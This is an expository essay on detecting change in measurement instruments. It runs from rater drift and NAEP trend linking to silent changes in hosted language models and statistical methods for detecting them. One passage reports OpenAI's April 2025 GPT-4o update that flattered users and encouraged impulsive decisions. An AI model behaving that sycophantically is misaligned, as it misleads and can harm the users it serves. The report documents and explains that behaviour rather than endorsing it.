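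*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) uses an extreme case to show how badly a change in the average score can mislead. Graders rescore a set of scripts, giving half of them a 1 and half a 2 regardless of the original score. They grade the same way whichever scripts the testers choose, but the change in the average depends on that choice. With 50 scripts originally scored 1 and 50 scored 2, the average stays at 1.5 and the graders seem not to have changed. With 10 ones and 90 twos, the average falls by 0.4 and the graders seem stricter. With 80 ones and 20 twos, it rises by 0.3 and they seem more lenient.

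Their remedy needs scripts that two people marked on the first occasion. Take all the scripts to which the first grader gave a 2. Some of them were lucky, so any second opinion will tend to be lower, even on the same day. The right comparison is therefore between the new grader's scores for such scripts and those of the original second grader. Donoghue and Sgammato make this comparison separately for each original score k and combine the results:

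E = Σ wₖ(x̄ₖ − ȳₖ) / √(Σ wₖ²sₖ²)

Here x̄ₖ and ȳₖ are the average second scores on the two occasions, sₖ is the standard error of their difference, and wₖ is how common score k was in the original marking. If the graders have not changed, E roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a value above about 2 or below about −2 suggests drift. This kind of analysis worked in their simulations, but the usual comparison of averages did not.

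Another approach is to add grader severity to the item response model. With a = 1, the chance of passing an essay task becomes 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b − c))), where c is the grader's severity. A strict grader looks the same as a weak batch of essays unless different graders have marked some of the same essays. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* recommends having most or all graders mark a large common set that covers the full range of scores.

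How much graders drift seems to vary a lot. During its 2004 trend assessment, NAEP had graders mark reading answers from 1999 again. NAEP's *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* reports that, for 13-year-olds, the new score matched the old one 60.5% of the time, while two graders working in 2004 agreed on 84.2% of that year's answers. The comparison with 1999 probably rests on a single question, because the lowest and highest agreement rates are also 60.5%. It measures how often the scores matched, not whether the new graders were stricter. In mathematics, where most written answers were simply right or wrong, graders in 2004 agreed about 99% of the time.

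Yen, Ochieng and colleagues, in *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, measured how year-to-year changes in grading affected pupils' results. They used reading and writing tests from a statewide assessment, with samples of about 1,200 pupils from one year and 2,000 from the next, and had the first year's answers rescored. The writing test had 32 to 40 multiple-choice questions and only one essay, yet correcting for the change in grading altered which pupils counted as proficient. The graders were not consistently stricter or more lenient across grade levels and subjects, so a single correction for the whole assessment would not have worked.

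*A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, a summary by the scoring company Measurement Inc. of research published in 2019, reports a more reassuring result. Graders became slightly stricter on some aspects of essays and moderately more lenient on others, but the accumulated effect on pupils' final scores was less than one point, on tests whose scales covered 432 to 582 points. The two findings are compatible, since a shift that barely changes the average can still move pupils near a pass mark across it.

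### Running the old and new versions together

When almost everything about an instrument changes at once, there may be no unchanged questions to serve as anchors. The alternative is an overlap period, ideally with a split-sample design, in which chance decides who gets which version. The effect of the change is then the difference between the two averages, and for simple random samples its standard error is

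√(s²_new / n_new + s²_old / n_old),

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n the number of people. With a standard deviation of 40 points, getting the standard error down to 1 point takes 3,200 people on each version, and getting it down to half a point takes 12,800. School surveys need more, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other. This is why a proper overlap is expensive.

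Ho (2022), in *Measuring Change in a Changing World*, ranks the options for NAEP as bronze, silver and gold. A bronze study puts a small number of old questions into the new test. A silver study runs both complete versions in the second year, and a gold study runs both in both years. Only the gold study can show whether the gap between the versions is stable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had a related problem in 1994, when swapping the two questionnaires overturned its first estimate. If scores cannot be converted between versions, a gold study still measures the change between the two years on each version. NAEP used this design when it moved from paper to digital tests.

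NAEP's 2004 update of its long-term trend assessment was a silver study in Ho's terms. NAEP replaced questions with outdated contexts, removed "I don't know" as an answer option and moved the background questions to the end. It stopped playing an audio tape of the mathematics questions and put reading and mathematics in separate booklets. It also began to offer accommodations to pupils with disabilities or still learning English, many of whom it had previously excluded.

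NAEP randomly assigned pupils within each school to the old version, called the bridge assessment, or the new one. About 28,000 pupils took the old version and about 46,000 took the new one. After 1986 NAEP had good reason to worry about context, so it took care to preserve the old conditions. It even kept writing questions in the bridge booklets where they came before reading questions, although it no longer planned to report writing scores.

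NAEP first analysed the 1999 and 2004 results from the old version together and put them on the existing scale. The 9-year-olds' average in reading rose from 212 to 219, and since the test was nearly identical, the rise reflected a change in the pupils. NAEP then linked the new version to the old one, leaving out all pupils identified as having a disability or learning English because the two versions had treated them differently. Random assignment had made the remaining groups comparable, so NAEP applied a linear conversion to the new scores that gave both groups the same mean and standard deviation. It then used the same conversion for everyone who had taken the new version.

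After this, average reading scores on the new version were 3 points lower for 9-year-olds and 2 points lower for the two older groups. Average mathematics scores were 2 points lower at all three ages. Only the 3-point difference was statistically significant. NAEP had expected slightly lower scores because the new version included more pupils who might struggle.

The conversion had already removed any overall difference in difficulty, so the close averages do not show that the two tests were equally difficult. The results for separate groups are better evidence. If the changes had made the test harder for girls and easier for boys, for example, one conversion could not have been right for both. NAEP compared results on the two versions by sex, race, region and type of school and found very few measurable differences. Nine-year-old boys scored 4 points lower on the new version in both subjects,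 and 17-year-olds at rural schools scored 4 points lower in mathematics. Wider inclusion may explain the boys' results, since schools identify more boys than girls as having disabilities. NAEP concluded that the trend could continue.

The 9-year-olds' reading scores show why both 2004 figures were needed. On the old version, the average rose 7 points, from 212 in 1999 to 219 in 2004. Comparing the 1999 average with the new version's 216 would show a rise of only 4 points. Later averages should be compared with the 216, because they include the same wider range of pupils.

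Sometimes it is more honest to publish a break in the series and start again. Shepard (2022), in *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations*, reports that NAEP did this for 12th-grade mathematics in 2005 and for science in 2009. The new science test covered more topics and put more emphasis on scientific practices, and NAEP judged that comparisons with earlier years were no longer appropriate. The 12th-grade mathematics test changed again in 2009, but a bridge study found the new version similar enough to continue the trend from 2005. Ho objects to charts that show a break as two lines with a step between them, because readers will assume they can slide one line up or down to meet the other.

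### Zwick's dilemma

In her 1992 article, Zwick described a basic dilemma for NAEP, which has to measure change while keeping up with advances in what schools teach and how testers test. An instrument that never changes becomes outdated, but updating it puts the trend at risk. Stedman (2009), in *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment*, notes that NAEP's trend assessment in science had begun before DNA testing, the Hubble Space Telescope and widespread concern about global warming. NAEP dropped it after 1999. Shepard points out that if schools start to teach things that a test does not include, pupils' gains will not show up in the results.

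Ho proposes replacing a few questions at a time, as statisticians replace outdated goods in a consumer price index. Each test would share enough questions with those of the previous four to eight years to allow sound comparisons over that period, even if none of the original questions were left.

Linking each test only to the next makes long-run comparisons weaker. If each link has an independent standard error of 1 point, a chain of nine links has a standard error of 3 points. The meaning of the score can also shift, and there is no direct way to check whether it has, because the first and last tests have no questions in common. Ho accepts this weakness because NAEP reports only on groups and attaches no consequences to any pupil's score. An exam board that has to apply the same pass mark to individual candidates every year has less freedom to accept it.

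NAEP keeps scores comparable by running a separate trend assessment alongside its main one, but this is hard to sustain. Haertel reported in 2016 that the trend assessment planned for that year had been postponed first to 2020 and then to 2024, mainly for budget reasons. The results of the two assessments also differ somewhat for the years they both cover. This does not show that either is wrong, because they use different questions and one selects pupils by age, the other by school grade.

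## How much have hosted models changed under the same name?

Unlike NAEP's staff, who knew when they had changed their test, people who use a hosted model often don't know when it has changed. They find out by sending it the same questions again or by reading the provider's account afterwards. Researchers and providers have documented many changes since 2023, from server faults that spoiled some answers to the replacement of an entire model. Nobody can calculate a rate of change from these cases, because the public record contains only the changes that somebody found and described.

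### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse, though their complaints are weak evidence because people who use a chatbot more also run into more of its limits. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same prompts on eight tasks, including writing code, answering medical exam questions and solving visual puzzles. They set the temperature to 0.1 to keep randomness low.

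In the best-known task, the models were told to think step by step and say whether a number was prime. The March version of GPT-4 got 84.0% right and the June version 51.1%. GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. The average length of GPT-4's replies fell from 638 characters to 4, because the June version skipped the reasoning and answered only yes or no. When Chen and colleagues left out the step-by-step instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, which narrowed the gap from 33 points to 9.

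These figures come from a revised version of the paper. In the first version, every number in the test was prime, and Gizmodo reported the result that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from nearly 100% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that such a test gives full marks to a model that calls every number prime and none to a model that calls every number composite (not prime). They tried the same versions of GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". In most cases, neither version did the divisions needed to check. On this view, the model's default answer had changed but its ability had not.

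For the revised paper, Chen and colleagues tested the models on 500 primes and 500 composites, drawing the composites at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. The June version labeled about 99% of the numbers composite, so it would have scored about the same by answering "composite" every time. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the June version.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the March version fits less well. Even if that version got every prime right, a total of 84% means that it also got at least 68% of the composites right, so it was not just guessing "prime". The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30 to prevent shortcuts such as looking at the last digit, whereas more than half of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even. A model that can spot even numbers and multiples of 5 will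 do much better on the revised test than on theirs. The March version seems to have had this modest skill, and the June version did not use it when given the same prompt. The test can't show whether the June version had lost the skill or would have used it with a different prompt.

The coding task had a similar weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that it tested whether a reply would run exactly as written, and the June version of GPT-4 had begun to put other text around its code, which made a reply fail even if the program was correct. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, told Scientific American that it was very hard to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

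The study compared two snapshots that OpenAI offered at the same time. It shows how much scores can change when a provider points an alias at a new snapshot, and how little warning users get from the alias. It is not evidence that either snapshot itself changed.

Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) followed an actual alias in *ChatLog*. From March 5, 2023, they sent `gpt-3.5-turbo` the same 1,000 questions three times a day and measured what share of the words in its answers also appeared in reference answers. The average was about 0.296 from March 24 to June 27 and 0.246 from June 28 to October 2. The drop at the end of June was 142 times its standard error. When they split each period in half, the halves did not differ by more than chance would explain. The model had changed in steps and stayed much the same in between, as one would expect from an alias that moves between versions. OpenAI's documentation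 said that it would update the name to its latest version.

Each month they also ran a set of standard benchmarks. On SQuAD, which tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage of text, the score fell from 58.07 in March to 48.20 in April. Most of the other scores moved much less that month, so a researcher who reran only one of those benchmarks might not have noticed a change.

### New weights under an old name

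It is no longer safe to assume that a model's abilities will stay largely the same over time. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this stability because developers regularly repeat fine-tuning, the cheaper late stage of training that shapes behaviour, but not the expensive stage before it. On July 31, 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek put a new version behind the name `deepseek-v4-flash`. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the company had repeated only the late stage of training. But the new version scored far higher on multi-step tasks with tools than the preview of V4 Pro, DeepSeek's more expensive model.

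DeepSeek makes such changes often and announces them. It moved `deepseek-chat` to a new version at least ten times between May 2024 and April 2026, with two of the moves a week apart. The effect on scores depends on the test. The March 2025 move raised the model's score by 5 points on MMLU-Pro, which tests broad knowledge, and by 20 points on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

Published before-and-after scores can reflect changes in the test setup as well as in the model. On October 17, 2026, DeepSeek updated the model behind `deepseek-flash`, five weeks after launching it. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, rose from 36.8 to 42.6. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, the score rose from 31.2 to 42.3. DeepSeek ran Terminal-Bench inside Anthropic's Claude Code for the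 October score, but did not say in its September entry what software it had used. Some of the 11-point rise may therefore come from a difference in software.

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then reversed the update because the new version was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful by itself, had together weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

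OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with an altered system prompt, and the old weights again. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes.

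OpenAI discovered the problem by monitoring how people used the new version and reading their feedback. Before the launch, its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Any anchor set has the same limitation, since fixed questions can only reveal changes in what they measure. OpenAI's account concerns ChatGPT, so it does not show that GPT-4o changed for customers who called it through an endpoint they chose.

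### Faults in the servers

In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic responded to complaints that Claude 3 had got worse since launch. He said every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran exactly the same software, so he saw no source of drift (quoted in Willison, 2024). Sixteen months later, the routing error, server misconfiguration and compiler bug mentioned earlier made answers worse without any change to the weights.

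Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of customer notices, dates the routing error to August 5 through September 4, 2025, with a growing effect from August 29. InfoQ, drawing on the company's later analysis, reported that the error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31. The misconfiguration corrupted some answers from Opus 4 and 4.1 for about three days and from Sonnet 4 for about eight. The bug in the compiler, which translates programs into chip instructions, disrupted the step that picks out the most probable next tokens and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

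Users noticed the problems first, and Anthropic thanked them for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs. It opened a public incident notice in early September, about four weeks after the routing error began, and published a full explanation on September 17. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different machines, so the reports did not point to any single cause.

An evaluator could easily have missed even the worst hour. Suppose that a model normally gets 80% of questions right but only 60% when a fault affects the request. With 16% of requests affected, the expected fall in its score is

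0.16 × (80 − 60) = 3.2 points.

That is less than the standard error of 4.2 points in the earlier example, which compared two separate runs of 200 questions. A larger test would have detected the fall, but by mid-September the same test would have shown nothing wrong.

### Default settings and standing instructions

Anthropic traced its problems of March and April 2026 to three separate changes in Claude Code. From March 4 to April 7, Claude Code set the models' default reasoning effort to medium instead of high, to shorten long waits. From March 26 to April 10, a bug made it discard most of a model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. The model therefore had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. From April 16 to 20, the system prompt included the instruction to write less.

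Anthropic announced the first change in a message inside the program, but most users kept the new default. The company describes no such notice for the other two before the explanation it published on April 23. Users' reports led it to start investigating in early March. At first Anthropic could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's use of the program reproduced the problems. Staff often used a different build from the public one, and two unrelated experiments helped hide the caching bug.

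The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found that it caused a 3% drop on one evaluation, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, only after running a broader set of evaluations and removing lines from the system prompt one at a time. Because the model and tasks stayed the same and only one line changed, Anthropic could attribute the drop to that line. An outside evaluator who compared Claude Code's scores in February and April would have measured the combined effect of the new default, the bug, the instruction and perhaps a new model.

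Anthropic found no effect on its API, which other programs use to call its models directly. Two evaluators who tested Opus 4.6 in early April, one through the API and the other through Claude Code, could therefore have got different results from the same weights. Claude Code can also affect scores for other companies' models. DeepSeek used it in October to test its own models, so a new default or a reworded instruction from Anthropic could in principle have changed DeepSeek's score.

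### When a name leads to a different model

A provider that wants to retire a model can let requests for it fail or send them to another model. On September 10, 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that from September 14 it would send every request for `deepseek-v4-pro` to the new V4.1 Flash, at that model's lower price, until a V4.1 Pro was ready. DeepSeek said it was doing this because V4.1 Flash had done better in several parties' tests of performance, cost and speed.

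DeepSeek cancelled the redirection and decided to keep V4 Pro available at its existing price, citing user demand. IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates the reversal to September 11, three days before the change was due.

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro scored 42.7 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, while the new model, V4.1 Flash, scored 36.8, or 39.1 on the text-only questions. On CyberGym, a test of computer security skills, V4.1 Flash scored 88.1 and V4 Pro 83.3. Evaluators using the unchanged name `deepseek-v4-pro` would therefore have recorded a decline on the first test and an improvement on the second, when they were comparing two different models. Customers who wanted a cheaper and faster service might still have welcomed the change.

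DeepSeek did redirect the names of its cheaper models. When it launched V4.1 Flash on September 10, it retired V4 Flash and, for compatibility, began sending requests for `deepseek-v4-flash` to the new model. That name had referred to a preview version in April and to the retrained version from July 31. The new model had a different architecture and could also interpret images. DeepSeek announced the redirection on the day it took effect and called it temporary. A program that used the old name would have kept working, so an evaluator who did not read the announcement would have had no error message to alert them to the change.

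### What happened to published studies

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examines how often published results from language models can be reproduced, and what prevents it. The researchers collected 85 articles that had used language models in experiments, 78 from one leading software engineering conference in 2024 and seven from another. Of the 69 articles that used OpenAI's models, 18 seemed at first to come with complete, working code and data, but the researchers managed to run only five of those 18.

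They repeated each of the five up to 30 times, or until the cost reached $500, and estimated the range that would contain 95% of the new scores. They considered an original score likely to be reproducible if it fell inside that range. For the larger studies, they repeated only part of the work.

| What the models did | Comparison with the original scores | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Translate code between programming languages | 79.9% correct from Python originally, 45.6–55.3% in the new runs | Not reproduced |
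| Summarise code | No original score inside the new range | Not reproduced |
| Write regular expressions (patterns for searching text) | 5 of 26 original scores inside the new range | Not reproduced |
| Find security flaws in code | About two-thirds inside the new range | Partly reproduced |
| Extract structure from computer logs | 25 of 32 inside the new range | Partly reproduced |

The results on security flaws were judged partly reproducible because some of the new scores varied so much that almost any original score would have fallen within their range. In one set-up, precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) ranged from 50% to 82% across the 30 runs. The new scores in the log study varied much less, and even the original scores that fell outside their range were close to it.

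Most of the failures were unrelated to model changes. Of the 85 articles, 35 provided no code or data and another 15 provided too little to recover the experiment, which ruled out 50 articles (59%) before anyone called a model. Among the 18 that had looked complete, the most common obstacles were missing files and unrecorded software library versions, each affecting six studies.

Retired models affected five of the 18 studies and were the only obstacle specific to commercial language models. Two of the five could still be run in part with a model that remained available. The other three also had other problems listed, such as faulty code or an outside service that no longer worked, so restoring the old models would probably not have been enough to make any of them run.

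Model retirement also caused problems in the studies that did run. Most of the experiments in the code summary study used `code-davinci-002`, which OpenAI had withdrawn, so nobody could repeat them. Angermeir and colleagues repeated a smaller comparison on a version of GPT-3.5 that was still available, and the study's main finding changed. The original authors' method of adding information to prompts still did slightly better than ordinary prompts for Java, but it did worse for Python and PHP. Angermeir and colleagues suspect that the model they used was newer than the original and needed different prompting.

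The code translation study shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a difference, even one far too large to be chance. The original authors specified only "GPT-4", so Angermeir and colleagues chose the snapshot `gpt-4-0613`. They also had to rebuild the software environment in which the translated programs ran. The success rate for translations from Python fell by roughly 28 points, and either change could have contributed. If the original authors kept GPT-4's translations, running them in the rebuilt environment would help separate the two effects. A low score would point to the environment, while a score near the original 79.9% would point to the model or to the way the new runs called it.

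The sample covers two conferences and one provider, and from the second conference Angermeir and colleagues took only articles with a badge for sharing materials, so the percentages may not apply to other fields. They also could not test OpenAI's promise that a pinned version stays stable, because too few of the studies had pinned one. Ten of the 18 apparently complete packages omitted the exact model version, so anyone repeating those studies would have to guess which system the original researchers had used.

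## Can an outsider detect that a model has changed?

Most of the changes described so far came to light because a provider announced them or users complained. An outsider can also look for changes by sending the same prompts to an endpoint on two occasions and comparing the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this comparison as a standard statistical problem, two-sample testing. P is the distribution of answers on the first occasion (the probability of each possible answer to each prompt), and Q is the distribution on the second. The null hypothesis is that P = Q. The evaluator has only a sample from each distribution, and tests whether the two samples differ by more than chance would explain.

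A test's false positive rate is how often it reports a change when there has been none. The evaluator chooses this rate, often 5%. The test's power is how often it reports a change that did happen.

With an open-weight model, the evaluator can generate the first sample by running the published weights on their own machine. The test then shows whether a host is serving the model as released. With a closed model, the first sample can only come from the endpoint itself, so somebody must have collected it before the change.

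### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Much of the variation in a model's answers is deliberate. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the software converts the logits into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the token with the highest logit, and at zero the software always picks that token, so the answer should be the same every time.

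Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why an unchanged model can give different results for the same request. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic can slightly change the logits for a request.

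A more common explanation is that a chip's many processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this, because a server that processes exactly the same batch twice gets exactly the same result. But users can't control which other requests are in their batch.

The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Later near-ties split the answers further, and the most common complete answer appeared only 78 times. Two answers picked at random would therefore have differed at least 92% of the time, although the model had not changed.

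This noise can affect scores as well as wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the batch size and the number and type of chips can change answers even when the model always picks the most probable token. The problem is worse for reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to different reasoning and sometimes a different result.

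Whoever runs the server can remove the noise. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed a trial workload from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding a similar option to SGLang, a program for running models on servers. An outsider can't switch on such an option, so they have to look for differences larger than those an unchanged endpoint produces.

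### Rerunning a benchmark

The most obvious test is to run the same benchmark again, as Tu and colleagues did when they followed an OpenAI alias in 2023, but this soon becomes expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench ran a benchmark on five hosted models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

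A benchmark score also omits most of the information in the answers. If a changed model gets ten questions wrong that it used to get right, and ten others right that it used to get wrong, its total score stays the same. An evaluator can catch this by averaging the absolute change in accuracy on each question, so that gains and losses don't cancel out. Chauvin and colleagues used this statistic with 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra as one of the methods they compared with their own.

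A benchmark covers only a narrow range of prompts. Gao and colleagues point out that monitoring services usually ask for short answers and have the model always pick the most probable token. Many customers ask for long answers at higher temperatures, where changes in the probabilities of less likely tokens also affect the output.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao and colleagues' method, Model Equality Testing, needs no answer key. In its basic form, the evaluator collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from each source. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. Apart from a scaling factor, the distance between the two sources is then

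average similarity within the first sample + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

Suppose answers from the same source match at 9 of 50 positions on average, and answers from different sources match at 7. The distance is 9 + 9 − 2 × 7 = 4. If the sources were the same, the distance would be close to zero.

A permutation test can show whether a distance of 4 is larger than chance would explain. The evaluator pools the answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the distance, then repeats this many times. If only 1% of the random splits give a distance of 4 or more, the p-value is 0.01.

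In laboratory trials, the test had a median power of 77.4% against two kinds of change that a host might make. Quantization stores the model's weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test also usually detected fine-tuning after just 42 steps of training on computer code, even though it prompted the model to continue passages from Wikipedia. An evaluator therefore doesn't need to guess what kind of change to look for.

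In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. Eleven produced measurably different outputs from the weights Meta had released. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Four companies passed every test, including Together AI, which study co-author Percy Liang co-founded. Only two of the nine, Fireworks and Together, had disclosed optimizations that could alter the answers. The study compared each endpoint with Meta's released weights, so the differences it found are not necessarily changes over time.

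*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied the test to three "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to provide access to well-known models. At one, the answers supposedly written by GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official models' answers on both a mathematics and a science benchmark.

### Tracking log probabilities

A sampled token shows which option was chosen, but not how likely the others were. Some endpoints also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually 5 to 20 of them. Chauvin and colleagues' method repeatedly sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records these log probabilities.

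The values fluctuate because of the noise described above, so the method compares averages. Let ā₁ᵢ and ā₂ᵢ be the average log probability of token i on the two occasions, and n the number of different tokens seen. The statistic is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |ā₁ᵢ − ā₂ᵢ|.

Take a case with only two tokens. Their averages are −0.40 and −1.20 on the first occasion and −0.55 and −1.00 on the second, so

S = (|−0.40 + 0.55| + |−1.20 + 1.00|) / 2 = (0.15 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.175.

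A permutation test, again, shows whether 0.175 is more than noise. If the log probabilities barely fluctuate, a handful of responses may be enough.

The leading token's probability has fallen from about 67% to 58%. Someone who could see only the sampled tokens would need more than 200 responses on each occasion for a fall of this size to reach two standard errors.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. They fine-tuned some, removed some of the weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher change score to an altered model than to an unaltered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The costs below are for collecting one set of responses every hour for a year, at GPT-4.1's prices.

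| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra benchmark | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probability tracking is its low price. It was also much better at detecting some very small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the algebra benchmark needed one in 16 to be removed and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three methods struggled to detect LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and changes the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning.

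Because the method is so cheap, Chauvin and colleagues could test 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Hourly monitoring requires a strict rule for what counts as a change, because a test at the usual 5% significance level would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed.

They calculated S by comparing each run of 24 responses with the previous 24. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The 1.0 threshold is demanding because it corresponds to the tokens' probabilities typically rising or falling by a factor of about 2.7. The shift of 0.175 in the example would not have counted, however clearly it stood out from the noise. The field study was therefore much less sensitive than the laboratory tests and probably missed smaller changes.

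It still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. An endpoint serving an open-weight model can change because the host decides which copy of the weights to run and with what software, even though anyone can download a fixed copy.

The imbalance is partly because most of the endpoints served open-weight models, but that doesn't seem to explain all of it. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years of monitoring (one endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for a year), or about 0.3 per endpoint-year. The other seven providers had 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 per endpoint-year.

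None of the changes were on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, which Chauvin and colleagues followed for a combined 6.9 endpoint-years. If large changes happen independently and at a steady rate, this result is compatible with up to about 0.43 of them per endpoint-year. It is good evidence that these endpoints were more stable than average, but not that they never changed.

The changes are "suspected" because no provider confirmed any of them. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to several providers about earlier findings in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

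### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that works without them. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most likely next token.

With two leading tokens, the probability of the one with the higher logit is

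p = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T)),

where the gap is the difference between the two logits. In an exact tie, each token has a 50% chance at any temperature above zero. Now suppose that a small change to the model opens a gap of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's chance rises only to 50.25%, and an evaluator would need about 320,000 answers on each occasion for the difference to reach two standard errors. At a temperature of 0.01, the chance rises to 73%, and 34 answers on each occasion are enough.

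Low temperatures help only if the prompt is close to the border. For two tokens, the theory behind the method comes down to a squared signal-to-noise ratio for each answer of

p(1 − p) × (δ / T)²,

where δ is how much the model change moves the gap. In a tie, p(1 − p) is always 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature falls. If one token is already ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, and the ratio falls to zero. The model then gives the same answer before and after a small change.

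Near-ties between two logits are common enough in practice to use, although an exact tie should almost never happen in theory. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to rounding and to the noise in hosted inference. That noise makes exact comparison impossible, but it helps this method by tipping a near-tie one way on some requests and the other way on others.

The evaluator finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The evaluator then collects 50 responses to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check needs only three responses per prompt. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, all three responses will match a quarter of the time. The probability of this happening on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%, so a model that suddenly gives only one answer to each prompt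 has probably changed.

On an extended version of the earlier laboratory test, with nine models, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best other method that used only the text of the answers had an AUC of 0.61 at that price. An improved version of Model Equality Testing reached 0.88 but cost $67 a year.

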